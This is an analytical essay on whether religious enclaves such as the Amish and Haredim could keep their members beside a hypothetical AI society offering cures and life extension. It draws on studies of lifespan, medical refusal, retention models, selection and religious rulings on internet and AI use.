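An Amish child who stays in the church gives up cars, television and high school but does not, on average, die younger. Cory Anderson told Penn State that Amish life expectancy is 81.2 years, a few years more than the average American's.

*Living the Good Life?* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2012) found a similar result. It compared 2,043 Old Order Amish from Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, who were born between 1890 and 1921 and lived to at least 30, with 5,079 white participants of about the same age in the Framingham Heart Study, which began following residents of a Massachusetts town in 1948. Amish men lived about three years longer than Framingham men, while the women in the two groups lived equally long. The Amish sample consisted of the ancestors of people who had joined later health studies, and those ancestors' siblings. It may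 lean slightly towards long lives, because people who died young had less chance of becoming ancestors.

Smoking could explain the men's advantage. About 52 percent of the Framingham participants smoked when they joined, and Mitchell and colleagues estimate very roughly that a smoking rate of 10 percent among the Amish could have given them as much as 5.9 extra years of life. The actual advantage, averaged over men and women, was only about a year and a half. If the estimate is roughly right, something else, perhaps their light use of medicine, was shortening Amish lives.

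The Amish use modern medicine lightly. Between 2002 and 2004, Lancaster's Amish had far fewer hospital stays than other white Americans of the same age, for nearly every kind of illness. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this mainly to Amish customs about when to see a doctor and to their refusal of health insurance, and can't tell whether more hospital care would lengthen Amish lives. But the Amish do go to modern hospitals. Hewner (1998), in *Fertility, migration, and mortality in an old order Amish community*, describes their use of medicine in New York State as "selective but appropriate", and found death rates 19 percent below the American rate of 1960.

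Haredim also use modern medicine. *I Would Consult a Doctor, But What the Rabbi Says Goes* notes that Israel's public health system is open to them, though Haredi women get little preventive care and often postpone treatment. *Religiosity Is Associated with Reduced Risk of All-Cause and Coronary Heart Disease*, a 32-year study of Jewish men, found the lowest death rate among the most observant, even though Haredi men had the lowest socioeconomic status.

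Young Amish and Haredi people have not had to accept shorter lives than their neighbours in order to stay in their communities, so their retention rates give no direct evidence of what a large gap in lifespan would do.

### Groups that refused effective treatment

Christian Science, which Mary Baker Eddy founded in nineteenth-century New England, teaches that false beliefs cause disease and that prayer can heal it. It was called America's fastest-growing religion in the 1920s, but was in steep decline by the 1940s at the latest. Religion Watch's *Christian Science looking to greater lay and community roles* (2024) summarises an article by Rolf Swensen that links the decline to advances in medicine.

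The church publishes no membership figures. Religion Watch's *Christian Science fending off obituaries through worldly adaptations* (2021) cites estimates from under 100,000 to over 400,000 worldwide. The number of American congregations is better known. It fell from 1,300 in 1995 to 800 in 2015, a rate that would halve it about every 29 years.

Medicine was only one cause of Christian Science's decline. In *The rise and fall of Christian science*, Stark (1998) blames the declining effectiveness of the church's healing compared with the alternatives, but also low fertility, a failure to pass the faith on to children, a loss of distinctiveness, and new careers for women. Swensen adds that the church offered little social life and did little missionary work.

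The membership figures suggest that the family problems were serious. *A Skeptic Looks at Christian Science*, which draws on Stark's article, reports that 30 percent of members were over 65, three times the national share, and that 70 percent were women, so at least four in seven of the women could not have had a husband in the church. A church with that membership would have shrunk even if medicine had not improved. The timing of the decline doesn't show whether better medicine contributed, because membership peaked at some point between the 1930s and the 1950s, and antibiotics came into general use in the middle of that period.

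Christian Scientists also lived among other Americans and could start seeing a doctor without losing a home or a trade. An enclave whose members would lose more by leaving might keep more of them.

Jehovah's Witnesses refuse only one medical treatment, blood transfusion, because the Bible tells Christians to abstain from blood. Pew Research Center's *A closer look at Jehovah's Witnesses living in the U.S.* found that 34 percent of Americans raised as Witnesses still identify as such, compared with 64 percent of those raised as Mormons. Converts make up 65 percent of adult Witnesses, so for every 100 adult members, about 103 people were raised as Witnesses, 68 of them left, and 65 outsiders joined. An enclave that attracted few converts would need Amish birth rates to survive such losses.

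The blood rule probably explains little of this. Most people go for decades without needing a transfusion, and Witnesses otherwise accept ordinary medicine. *Religiosity and Attitudes towards Health, Disease, Death and the Use of Stimulants* reports that 168 of 171 Witnesses surveyed said they followed their doctors' recommendations. A better test would compare members who had faced a transfusion, for themselves or a child, with members who had not.

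Jehovah's Witnesses have relaxed their rule against blood transfusion. In March 2026 the Governing Body, which sets doctrine, let members store their own blood for later use, according to AABB's *Jehovah’s Witnesses to Permit Autologous Blood Transfusion* (2026). In September it also let them follow their own consciences on red cells, white cells, plasma and platelets from donors, according to Jehovah’s Witnesses' *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*. The ban on whole blood remains, but hospitals mostly transfuse components, so few patients will now have to choose between obeying the rule and surviving.

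The official reason for the change is that the Bible doesn't comment on such decisions, and there is no evidence that members leaving forced it. Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute* (2026) cautions that the Witnesses have not abandoned their teaching on blood. Still, a church of some nine million people gave up most of the practice while keeping the principle, and an enclave that refused AI medicine could do the same.

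### Do people want much longer lives?

In 2013, Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* asked 2,012 American adults whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. Fifty-six percent said no, although 68 percent thought most other people would say yes. The median age respondents hoped to reach was 90.

The 2013 question deliberately left open how healthy a 120-year-old would be. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, found that promising good health made people favour longer lives "by an order of magnitude". McKeever (2026), in *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, describes a survey of 1,000 Americans in which 64 percent said they would accept a shorter life if it were free of physical and mental decline. An AI society might offer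 long lives without that decline, so the 2013 answers probably understate its appeal.

Pew Research Center found that people who believed in life after death were about as likely as others to want the treatments for themselves. Church attendance made more difference in some groups. Among white evangelical Protestants, 22 percent of those who attended at least weekly wanted the treatments, compared with 40 percent of those who went less often. *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span* found that the more religious people were, the less ethical they considered treatments against ageing.

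Members of a devout enclave would probably be closer to the 22 percent. Even at that rate, an enclave that would otherwise keep 85 percent of its young would keep only about 66 percent if everyone who wanted the treatments left before having children. That is slightly too low to maintain a population with three children per woman.

People may want a treatment without being willing to leave home for it, though. In McKeever's survey, 42 percent would take a daily pill to make their cells younger if regulators approved it, but only 9 percent would leave their relationship for ten more healthy years. Buder and Biró (2026), in *Longevity*, surveyed 5,000 people in five countries and found that only a minority would make deliberate sacrifices for a long and healthy life. These results are encouraging for an enclave, since leaving it could well mean leaving a husband or wife. But ten years is far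 less than several hundred, and most respondents were not facing death.

Buder and Biró also found that, everywhere except Japan, older people hoped to reach a higher age than younger people did. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because people can't hope to die at an age they have already passed. But the finding suggests that a 20-year-old's indifference to long life is a poor guide to what she will want at 60.

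### Why years of life differ from money

A higher income usually becomes less tempting as a person settles down. A woman who turns it down at 20 may have a husband, three children and a farm by 30, and every year she waits leaves less time to enjoy the extra money. But a longer life becomes more tempting as she ages. If the AI society could still make her young again at 75, she would be choosing between five more years of life and several hundred.

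She would also face the choice many times, such as when she found a lump in her breast, when her father's memory began to fail, or when her child had a fever that would not break. If each adult faced five such occasions in a lifetime, and one in ten of those remaining left each time, only 59 percent would still be there after the fifth. These numbers are invented, but they show how a community could lose two fifths of its adults without ever losing many at once.

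People who leave because of illness may also lose less by going. Someone who leaves for money usually goes alone and loses her family. If her mother's life is at stake, her sisters may come too, and relatives who would have condemned her for wanting a car might forgive her.

The effect on births depends on when people leave. A couple who leave at 70 have already raised their children in the enclave, so their leaving doesn't change the growth factor unless their children follow. If a couple leave at 28 to save a sick baby, the enclave loses the baby and any children they have later. Medicine for children and young parents therefore matters much more to the enclave's survival than medicine for the old.

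### Small losses over very long lives

If a constant share *a* of adults leaves each year, the share still there after *n* years is (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The *annual leaving rate*, *a*, can look harmless over an ordinary adult life of 60 years and still empty a community over 500:

| Annual leaving rate | Still there after 60 years | After 200 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 82% | 61% |
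| 0.5% | 74% | 37% | 8% |
| 2% | 30% | 2% | less than 0.01% |

The kibbutzim lost about 2 percent of their members a year during their crisis. To keep 74 percent of its adults for 500 years, an enclave could lose only about 0.06 percent a year, or one adult in 1,700.

The formula underestimates how many people stay in the long run, because some people are more likely to leave than others. Suppose half the adults leave at a rate of 0.9 percent a year and the other half at 0.1 percent, so the average starts at 0.5 percent. After 60 years 76 percent remain, almost the same as before. After 500 years 31 percent remain, compared with 8 percent under a uniform rate, because the people most likely to leave did so early and most of the others are firmly attached. People who return after a few decades outside would raise the share further.

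An enclave's members would live 500 years only if it accepted life extension. An enclave that refused it would have to keep each adult for only about 60 years, but a larger share of its members would probably leave each year, since they would be giving up more by staying.

### Three policies on medicine

An enclave could refuse both the new cures and longer life, accept both, or accept the cures alone.

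If the enclave refused both, births and the succession of generations could continue much as they do among the Amish today. Parents would die at around 80 and leave their farms to their children, and new leaders would replace old ones. But members would leave at every serious illness, and those who left would stay alive. A woman dying at 80 might have a sister outside who had left at 20, still looked 20, and could offer the dying woman's grandchildren a home.

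An enclave that accepted both would give its members no medical reason to leave, but they could not keep having large families for long. Even if every couple had only two children, with nobody leaving or dying, after ten generations there would be eleven generations alive at once and eleven times as many people to feed. If nobody died and 0.5 percent of its 10,000 adults left each year, the enclave would need only 50 new adults a year to stay the same size, compared with about 190 if adult lives lasted 60 years.

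With so few children, the enclave would depend less on their loyalty. Even if all of them left, the founders could keep it going for centuries, so it might survive without ever persuading a new generation that its way of life was worth keeping.

Old people who stayed alive would also keep their positions. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has pointed out that cultures change partly because old people die, and that this source of change would disappear if they stopped dying. Church leaders who set the rules in 2025 could still be enforcing them in 3025. He was discussing churches that use AI to shut out other views, but the point also applies to a community that accepts only life-extending medicine.

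Elders who never died might be less secure than this suggests, because over a thousand years they could change their minds or leave. But if the doubters among them left first, those who remained would be the strictest, and the rules could become harsher with no new generation taking over to soften them. Young people would suffer most. A man who expected to take over his father's farm could wait centuries for it, and he might leave even if he agreed with every rule. The enclave could reduce this danger by limiting how long anyone held office or land.

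Accepting cures but refusing longer life seems the most promising policy. It would save the sick baby and the mother with cancer, and so prevent the crises most likely to make young families leave. People would still die in old age, so births, inheritance and leadership could continue as before. This policy also comes close to the wishes of most Americans in McKeever's survey, who said they wanted a healthy life even if it is shorter.

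An enclave would find it hard to decide which treatments to allow. Cancer, heart disease and dementia become more common with age, so curing each of them as it appeared would make lives much longer. The enclave might accept treatments for particular diseases and refuse any that slowed ageing itself, but one drug could do both. It might instead stop all new treatments at 85. That rule is clear, but it would mean letting a woman of 86 die of a disease that could have been cured when she was 84. Jehovah's Witnesses had already permitted some smaller fractions of blood before they changed their rules on blood twice in 2026.

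Someone would have to interpret any of these rules, and Haredim already have people who do this. According to *We think this way as a society!*, Haredi medical charities combine medical expertise with the authority of rabbis, whose approval can make a technology "kosher". An enclave could use a similar body to judge each treatment, though the body's decisions would affect how long people in the community lived.

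### Refusing longer life for a child

American law treats a parent's refusal of treatment for a child differently from an adult's refusal of treatment for herself. Bernice Brooks, a Jehovah's Witness, had made clear that she would not accept blood, but a court appointed someone to consent for her and doctors gave her a transfusion. In 1965 the Supreme Court of Illinois ruled that this had been wrong. Bioethics Today explains that a competent adult may refuse treatment on religious grounds even if doctors believe it would save her life.

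Parents have less freedom to refuse medical treatment for their children than for themselves. The principle comes from *Prince v. Massachusetts*, a 1944 case about a nine-year-old who handed out religious literature with her aunt. The US Supreme Court upheld the aunt's conviction under child labour laws. It said that parents may make martyrs of themselves, but not of children too young to make that choice. Later courts applied this to medicine. In San Diego, social workers twice obtained emergency orders to give Angelica Niebla transfusions over her parents' objections, when she was 12 and when she was 15. In 1992, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the family's constitutional claims.

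If similar law applied in an AI society and AI medicine could cure leukaemia, a court would order treatment for an enclave child who had it, even if her parents objected. The parents could still refuse the same cure for themselves.

Ageing fits these cases less well, because it does not endanger a healthy ten-year-old. If the treatment works just as well at 18 or 40, she loses nothing if her parents wait, and she can decide for herself as an adult. The reasoning in *Prince* would then favour not intervening, as long as she learned that the treatment existed and could get it later.

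The dispute becomes hard if the treatment has to begin in childhood. Those who want the state to step in could argue that a girl whose parents refuse it will die four centuries before her cousins outside, and that she can never undo the decision. They could add that treating her leaves her more choices, because she may be able to stop and age normally if she later objects.

Her parents could answer that 80 years has been a full life in every society so far, so they are not making a martyr of anyone. They might ask why the Supreme Court, which let Amish parents keep their children out of high school in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, should not let them pass on an ordinary human lifespan. They could also deny that the treatment leaves her choice as open as it seems. A girl who grows up untreated can join the church at 20 and live as her parents did. If the state has treated her, she may first have to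 give up several hundred years of life that she already has, and no Amish church has ever asked that of anyone seeking baptism.

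## How departures change the people who remain

The young people who find life in an enclave hardest are the most likely to leave. Those who stay to raise the next generation are therefore better suited to that life, on average, than their generation as a whole. If their children take after them, through upbringing or genes, fewer of them will want to leave. Retention could then rise even if neither the rules nor the outside world changed, and a community that had lost most of its members might grow again from the families that remained.

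### A community with two kinds of family

Suppose that 80 percent of an enclave's families keep 90 percent of their children, and the other 20 percent keep only 40 percent. All have the same number of children, and people marry partners from the same kind of family. Average retention is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80 percent.

Of every 100 children, 72 stay from the firm families and 8 from the loose ones. If they all raise the same kind of family as their parents did, loose families fall from 20 to 10 percent of the total, and average retention in the next generation is 85 percent. The table also shows what happens if only half of those who stay take after their parents, while the other half divide 80 to 20 whatever their parents were like:

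| Generation | All take after their parents | Half do | None do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80% |
| 2 | 85.0% | 82.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 87.6% | 83.2% | 80% |
| 4 | 88.9% | 83.4% | 80% |
| 5 | 89.5% | 83.4% | 80% |

With weaker inheritance, most of the gain disappears and the rise is over after about three generations.

Sorting matters more in a community with heavy losses. Suppose an enclave of 1,000 adults has the opposite mix, with 80 percent loose families, and women have three children each. At first it keeps half its children. If that rate held, it would have about 240 adults after five generations. But if all the children who stay take after their parents, retention climbs from 50 to 83 percent. The number of adults falls to about 650 after two generations, then recovers to about 960 after five.

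The recovery depends on the firm families, which grow by 35 percent a generation in this example. If the AI society's offer cut the share of children they keep from 90 to 60 percent, these families would shrink by 10 percent a generation, and sorting could not save the enclave.

### Families that lose several children

Greksa and Korbin's study of the directory for Geauga County, Ohio, provides evidence that children are more likely to leave the Amish in some families than in others. At least one later child had left in 60 percent of families whose first-born had left, compared with 15 percent of families whose first-born had stayed. Some families had only one grown child and so could not lose a later one, but excluding them would raise the 15 percent only to about 18.

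Only 22 of the 674 families with grown children had four or more children leave, but these 22 accounted for 37 percent of everyone who left. On average they lost 62 percent of their children, and one family lost eleven. Another 78 families lost exactly one child.

Part of this clustering comes from timing. People in Geauga's older cohorts left much more often than those in its younger ones, and siblings tend to grow up in the same period. Even if all families were alike, the brothers and sisters of leavers would therefore leave more often than other people. The cohort figures suggest that this alone would make about 14 percent of leavers' siblings leave, against 8 percent of everyone else's. The actual contrast is larger. Among second- to seventh-born children, at least 32 percent left if the next older child had left, compared with about 6 percent if that child had stayed. (Greksa and Korbin's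 own tables make the contrast larger still, because they count families with no next child as if that child had stayed.)

Leaving runs in families, but the directory can't show why. Greksa and Korbin suspect that some parents are less successful at passing on Amish values. They also suggest that a younger brother may learn about life outside from an older brother who left, and decide to follow after seeing him do well. Other possible explanations are that siblings lived through the same quarrel in their congregation, or that they share genes.

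These causes would have different effects on an enclave. If parents pass on a weak attachment to the community, then when their children leave, fewer people in the next generation will be weakly attached. If people who leave inspire their siblings to follow, each departure makes another more likely, and heavy losses could grow.

Birth order gives a rough test of whether children follow older siblings who leave. If they do, first-borns should leave least, because they have no older sibling to follow. In Geauga, 8.2 percent of first-borns had left, compared with 9.5 percent of seventh-borns, with no trend in between. In the Elkhart-LaGrange settlement in Indiana, Meyers found that older siblings were slightly more likely to leave than younger ones. Neither result suggests that older siblings have a strong influence, though the children at each position did not all grow up in the same years.

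Data on grandchildren would be better evidence. If the children who stayed Amish in those 22 families later saw many of their own children leave, weak attachment probably passes down the generations. A researcher would need several decades of directories to check this.

### Rowthorn's model of an inherited leaning

In *Religion, fertility and genes* (2011), the economist Robert Rowthorn modelled what would happen if a leaning towards religion were partly genetic. He assumed that culture alone determines how many children people have, with religious couples having more, and that a "religiosity gene" affects only whether people are drawn to religion. *Model predicts 'religiosity gene' will dominate society* (2011), a PhysOrg article, explains that this one gene stands for many genetic factors that might together have such an effect.

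In each generation, children inherit versions of the gene from their parents and grow up in their parents' culture. As adults, they may switch between religious and secular life before they marry and have children. *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating*, which adapts Rowthorn's model, describes four switching rates, one for each combination of genetic type and upbringing.

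In a hypothetical group of 200 young people with a religious upbringing, half carry the gene. If 90 percent of carriers and 60 percent of the others stay religious, 150 people stay, and 60 percent of them are carriers. They marry each other and have six children per couple. Of these 450 children, 270 are carriers if each child inherits carrier status from one parent at random. The 50 who left also marry each other and have two children per couple, which adds 50 children, 10 of them carriers. Carriers make up 56 percent of all the children, up from 50 percent of the parents' generation, even though a quarter of that generation left. Retention in the religious group will rise from 75 percent in the parents' generation to 78 percent in the children's.

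Marriage within the group keeps the gene concentrated in large families. If religious people often married secular partners, who are less likely to carry it, more children in large families would be born without it. Rowthorn concludes that the gene will eventually predominate despite many defections, so long as religious people keep having more children than secular people and marry mainly among themselves.

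*Heritability of religion and fertility* (Collins, 2011) reports that if religious people have two or three times as many children as others, the population changes greatly within five to ten generations. If they have only 1.3 times as many, a rare gene might need several hundred generations to become dominant. Even when half of the religious group defects, the gene reaches most of the population within 20 generations, or about 600 years.

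Rowthorn derived his result from a model and did not measure any such gene. One sceptic, writing on the PLOS DNA Science blog, asked whether the gene was supposed to make collagen, a clotting factor or a digestive enzyme. That objection is weaker if the gene only stands in for many small influences. A bigger problem is that the result depends on a large gap in birth rates lasting for centuries, and high birth rates have seldom lasted.

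In the model, the gene spreads, but the religious community may remain small. Defectors carry the gene into secular society, where many of their descendants inherit it but live secular lives. "Genes are not destiny," Rowthorn told PhysOrg. An enclave could likewise send many people with its temperament into the AI society and still disappear.

The evidence on whether leaving religion is heritable is mixed. *Is Apostasy Heritable?* (Freeman, 2019) compared 127 pairs of identical twins with 210 pairs of fraternal twins, all white Americans, from adolescence to early adulthood. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, genes are a likely reason. Freeman estimated that genes explained 75 percent of the variation in giving up a religious affiliation, 34 percent in ceasing to pray, and none in ceasing to attend services or other religious activities.

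Only about 12 percent of the sample had given up their affiliation, so the 75 percent figure depends on a few dozen people. Larger twin studies have found that religious affiliation passes down mainly through upbringing, while attitudes and practices are moderately heritable. The people in all these studies could change religion without losing their home or their trade. Among the Amish, where people risk more by leaving, genes might matter more or less than in other churches.

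### Selection for an Amish personality

Weight and Harpending (2016), in *Some Uses of Models of Quantitative Genetic Selection in Social Science*, tried to estimate how much ten generations of departures could have changed the Amish. They used a personality test that an earlier researcher had given to 25 Amish and 25 non-Amish young men in Daviess County, Indiana. From its 16 scores they calculated the single scale on which the men differed most, and it separated the two groups almost completely. The Amish men described themselves as more conscientious and self-controlled, more traditional and more humble. Weight and Harpending called a man's position on this scale his "Amish Quotient", or AQ.

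They then applied the *breeder's equation*, which farmers and biologists use to predict the effect of selective breeding:

change in the next generation = h² × S

S is the difference between the average of the people who become parents and the average of everyone in their generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the differences between people that comes from the added effects of their genes. Weight and Harpending assumed a heritability of 0.5 and supposed that the 10 percent of young people with the lowest AQ leave in each generation. Removing the bottom tenth of a bell curve raises the average of the rest by 0.20 standard deviations. (In a bell curve, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) The children's average therefore rises by

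0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 standard deviations.

After ten generations, or about 250 years, the total is one standard deviation. If 0.75 is the right heritability, it is 1.5.

The difference Weight and Harpending had to explain was larger, with the two groups' averages 2.8 points apart. They treat this as 2.8 standard deviations, which selection would have needed 28 generations, or 700 years, to produce. But the standard deviation within each group was about 1.32 points, so the gap was 2.1 standard deviations and would have taken about 21 generations. That is still about twice as long as the Amish have lived in America. Weight and Harpending conclude that other forces, such as upbringing, account for most of the difference.

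Higher losses in the past would narrow the gap between the model and the data. If the bottom 20 percent had left in every generation, ten generations would have produced a change of about 1.75 standard deviations. However, the model also assumes that AQ alone determines who leaves. Selection is weaker when a man with a high AQ leaves to marry a Mennonite, or when one with a low AQ stays because his father gives him a farm.

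The data can't settle how much of the gap is genetic. They come from 50 men in one county, and a man whose parents taught him to be humble will probably describe himself that way whatever his genes. Nobody had measured the heritability of AQ, so Weight and Harpending assumed a value of 0.5, which is typical of other psychological traits. The study also didn't follow the Amish men to see whether those with low scores left.

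Weight and Harpending also suggest that selection explains why fewer Amish young people leave than in the past, but the Geauga departure rate fell too fast for selection alone to explain. About 31 percent of people born between 1928 and 1937 left, compared with 5 percent of those born thirty years, or roughly one generation, later. If the 31 percent with the lowest AQ left and heritability were 0.5, the next generation's average AQ would rise by about 0.26 standard deviations. With the same pressure to leave, about 23 percent of that generation would still go, or about 16 percent if children inherited their parents' AQ perfectly. Sorting may have contributed to the fall, but something else, such as the acceptance of factory work, must have contributed more.

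The same equation implies that a new enclave would probably lose the most children in its first generation, before sorting had had time to work. If the founders' dislike of AI were two standard deviations above the population mean and its heritability were 0.5, their children's dislike would average only one standard deviation above the mean, unless the founders' teaching made up the difference.

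Sorting might also have prepared a community for different temptations from the ones an AI society would offer. Over ten generations, the Amish have lost people who minded doing without high school and, later, cars. Those who remain may be content without either, but that doesn't mean they would turn down a cure for ageing.

### Losing reformers, skills and marriage partners

The people who leave may also be the ones a community most needs, like the skilled members who left the kibbutzim. According to Peaceful Societies, Paul Nisley surveyed 61 former Amish who had earned at least a bachelor's degree. Twenty-three had gone to college mainly out of curiosity and love of learning. One had excelled at school and said it was better than hauling manure.

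Nisley chose people with degrees for his survey, and many came from the Beachy Amish, who allow cars, so it doesn't show that leavers are abler than stayers. But the people he surveyed had abilities that an Amish settlement could have used, for instance in its schools. Their most common reason for leaving was unhappiness with their church's rules and customs, so some might have pressed for change if they had stayed.

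An enclave that loses its critics may become more loyal and less able to adapt. For example, if everyone in Geauga who disliked the old ban on factory work had left, there might have been nobody to argue for lifting it. The Amish men in Weight and Harpending's data stood out for traits such as tradition and humility, which would help people keep an agreed way of life but might make them slow to question a rule that was driving their children away.

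A shrinking community also runs short of people to marry. Amish congregations in Geauga averaged about 154 people in 1993. If their ages were spread evenly from birth to 80, a congregation of that size would have only six or seven men aged 18 to 24, and a young woman might be related to several of them. The whole settlement would have about 365 men in that age group. An Amish congregation can be small because there are others nearby, but an isolated enclave of the same size would send some of its young people away to find a husband or wife.

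According to Weight and Harpending, persecution and political sanctions scattered the Amish of Europe so widely that they could not form cohesive communities, and they eventually assimilated. No Old Order Amish remain in Europe. The American Amish, by contrast, descend almost entirely from about 200 eighteenth-century founders, according to an article quoted in a comment on *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*. A few hundred people can therefore be enough to start a large population if they can find one another and have large families.

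A community can lose skills while it still has enough people for its members to find spouses. If one adult in 100 is a blacksmith, a community of 1,000 adults has ten and can lose several. A community of 100 has one, and if he leaves before training an apprentice, the others must learn the trade from books or buy their tools from outside. The same is true of a midwife or a schoolteacher. In the earlier example of a community that shrinks and recovers, an enclave that began with 100 adults would fall to about 65 and have to survive at about that size for a generation before growing again. If a few people who were hard to replace left, the enclave could end before it recovered. Several small enclaves could reduce the danger by sharing teachers and craftsmen and letting their young people meet.

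## Phones, the internet and AI inside the boundary

Young people don't have to leave a community to encounter the outside world. Most Haredim in Israel now go online, and some Amish businessmen in Ohio use a chatbot to write their emails. An enclave beside an AI society would have to decide how much of that society to let in, and its members might not obey the decision.

### Haredi internet use

The share of Haredi adults in Israel who use the internet rose from 28 percent in 2008–2009 to 69 percent in 2023–2024, according to Cahaner and Malach. It stayed near 43 percent between 2012 and 2017, then reached 54 percent in 2018–2019 and 68 percent in 2021–2022. The pandemic probably explains part of the last jump, because it moved lessons and medical appointments online.

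Even the 69 percent figure may be too low. In a report for the Institute for Strategy and Haredi Policy, Regev and Miletzky put internet use at 68 percent in 2024, but note that the government survey had stopped counting browsing on smartphones. The Israel Internet Association's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022) includes a telephone survey of 795 Haredim, about 80 percent of whom used the internet in their daily lives.

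Haredim use the internet mostly for practical purposes. Regev and Miletzky found that 63 percent of Haredim use email and 51 percent use government services online, but only 14 percent use social networks or discussion groups. Just over half of families have a connection at home, and many people go online at work or in supervised internet rooms. Many Haredi schools make parents declare that they have no computer at home, yet 64 percent of families own one. Presumably some of these families choose more lenient schools and others sign the declaration anyway.

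### Filtered phones and rulings on AI

Many Haredim carry a "kosher" phone, which filters the internet or has no browser. In 2012, about 40,000 Haredi men filled the New York Mets' stadium to hear rabbis attack the internet, and an industry making such devices grew up afterwards. The anthropologist Ayala Fader told Keene, in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, that the leaders originally wanted a total ban. They soon realised this was impossible and settled for filtering.

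The filters often fail. A leading yeshiva in Jerusalem gave its students approved phones to compete with smartphones disguised as kosher ones. Each student left a cheque for 1,500 shekels as security against deliberately breaking the restrictions. The Yeshiva World's *YESHIVA SHOCK* (2026) reports that in September 2026, students trying to download Torah lessons discovered a fault that let them install almost any app. A month earlier, an Israeli High Court judge said that a significant percentage of Haredim carry a kosher phone for show but use a smartphone. The Haredi party Shas called the remark brazen, The Yeshiva World reported. The judge gave no figure, so the remark is weak evidence of how common second phones are.

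AI is harder to keep out than the internet because people can reach it by text message or an ordinary phone call. In an emergency address in May 2026, the leader of the Satmar Hasidim said that families could once keep computers and smartphones out of the house but could not do the same with AI. Israel National News reports that he told his followers to avoid any device that could connect to AI, including kosher phones, and to report anyone they knew who used it.

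Other groups have set different limits. The Skver Hasidim of New Square, New York, banned AI in 2023, as Shtetl reported. Pardes' *Hasidic approaches to AI* (2025) reports that within days a member of another Hasidic movement had built Kosher.Chat, a filtered version of ChatGPT that officially answered only questions unrelated to Torah. The Karlin-Stolin Hasidim barred teenagers from using AI on their own but let adults use it to look up specific, necessary information, according to Israel National News.

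In February 2026, the rabbis of the Gur Hasidim issued a letter forbidding any conversation with an AI, even for work, according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). They still allowed supervised use of some tools that only produce an output, such as a picture. The article quotes the letter's complaint that many people had found in AI "a new, available and convenient friend". The rabbis were worried about whom their followers talked to, as well as what they might see.

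Haredi leaders who met in Lakewood, New Jersey, in January 2026 had similar concerns. One rabbi who attended told Keene that people who get used to chatbots agreeing with them will be unable to handle friction with others. The leaders also objected that AI removes the toil from Torah study, because they regard that toil as part of what makes the study holy. They planned a communal fast and measures to block AI on phones.

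It is unclear how many people obey. *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) quotes Keene's remark that a rabbi's strictness doesn't matter if nobody follows the rule. A 32-year-old from a very conservative Lithuanian community told Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, that everyone there consults ChatGPT. Some of his friends had removed their stricter filters because the filters interfered with their work. Rabbi Binyamin Chuta, who vehemently opposes AI, said that his own daughters, including a graphic designer and an accountant, use it regularly.

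### Chatbots in Amish country

In May 2026, New York magazine published Erik German's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI*, a report from Holmes County, Ohio. German visited Daniel Wengerd, an Old Order minister whose church bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and filtered internet access. Wengerd had asked a chatbot to help write a Valentine's note to his wife, who noticed that it did not sound like him.

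His relatives mostly use AI for business. Harrison Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* reports that Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people at a metal-fabrication company, told German he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes how Lewis Wengerd, 21, called ChatGPT's telephone number from his flip phone when he needed to research an excavating machine and had no computer nearby.

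Marcus Yoder, a historian in Holmes County, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish there are online and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000, that would be fewer than 2,000 people. Amish America notes that the estimate may not account for teenagers, some of whom have easier access to smartphones than their parents do.

The people German met kept their computers at work. John Wengerd, 19, said he couldn't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, because at home he was riding a horse or feeding chickens. The arrangement resembles the older Amish practice of putting a telephone in a shed instead of the kitchen. But it relies on separating work from home, and people can carry a mobile phone between the two. Peaceful Societies' *Amish Adopt, but Question, Modern Technology* (2017) described young Amish people's growing use of smartphones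 as farmland ran short and more of them went into business.

Some Plain businesses use machines with deliberately limited functions. For 21 years, Allen Hoover has sold text-based computers from Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, to Amish and traditional Mennonite customers. In *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), he says the work "has not made me a popular person". An enclave could ask for similar machines, perhaps an AI that only diagnoses sick cows. Somebody would still have to check that it did nothing else, which might be hard without outside experts.

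### Does going online make people leave?

No study seems to have followed young Amish or Haredi people to see whether those who went online were more likely to leave. Even if one found that they were, the internet might not be the cause. A young man who already doubts his faith has more reason to buy a secret smartphone, just as many former Haredim joined the army after deciding to leave.

Malki, a 21-year-old who left a Hasidic community, told Spiriton that she could not imagine having done so without AI. She had already used the internet and was thinking about leaving when she began to use AI. It may have made her departure easier or sooner, but we can't tell from her story whether she would have stayed without it. Lovina Zook grew up in a conservative Amish community without ever using a phone or computer, and she left too. CBS News' *How Lovina Zook left the Amish and found an online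 audience* (2026) reports that she now has six million followers.

The timing of Haredi losses gives a rough check on whether the internet is their main cause. People born in 1992–1996 turned 20 between 2012 and 2016, when internet use was flat. Figures from Out for Change show that their losses were 1.0 percentage point higher than the previous cohort's. People born in 1997–2001 turned 20 while internet use was rising from about 43 to 68 percent, and their losses rose by another 1.2 points. If the internet were the main cause, the second rise should have been much larger. But the younger group has had less time to leave, so its final losses may be higher.

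In Regev and Miletzky's figures, home internet connections are most common among Haredi families with parents in their forties and fifties, well past the age at which most people who leave have gone. Many people seem to connect for work, so comparing connected and unconnected families is risky, because any difference in how many children leave could come from the parents' jobs or income.

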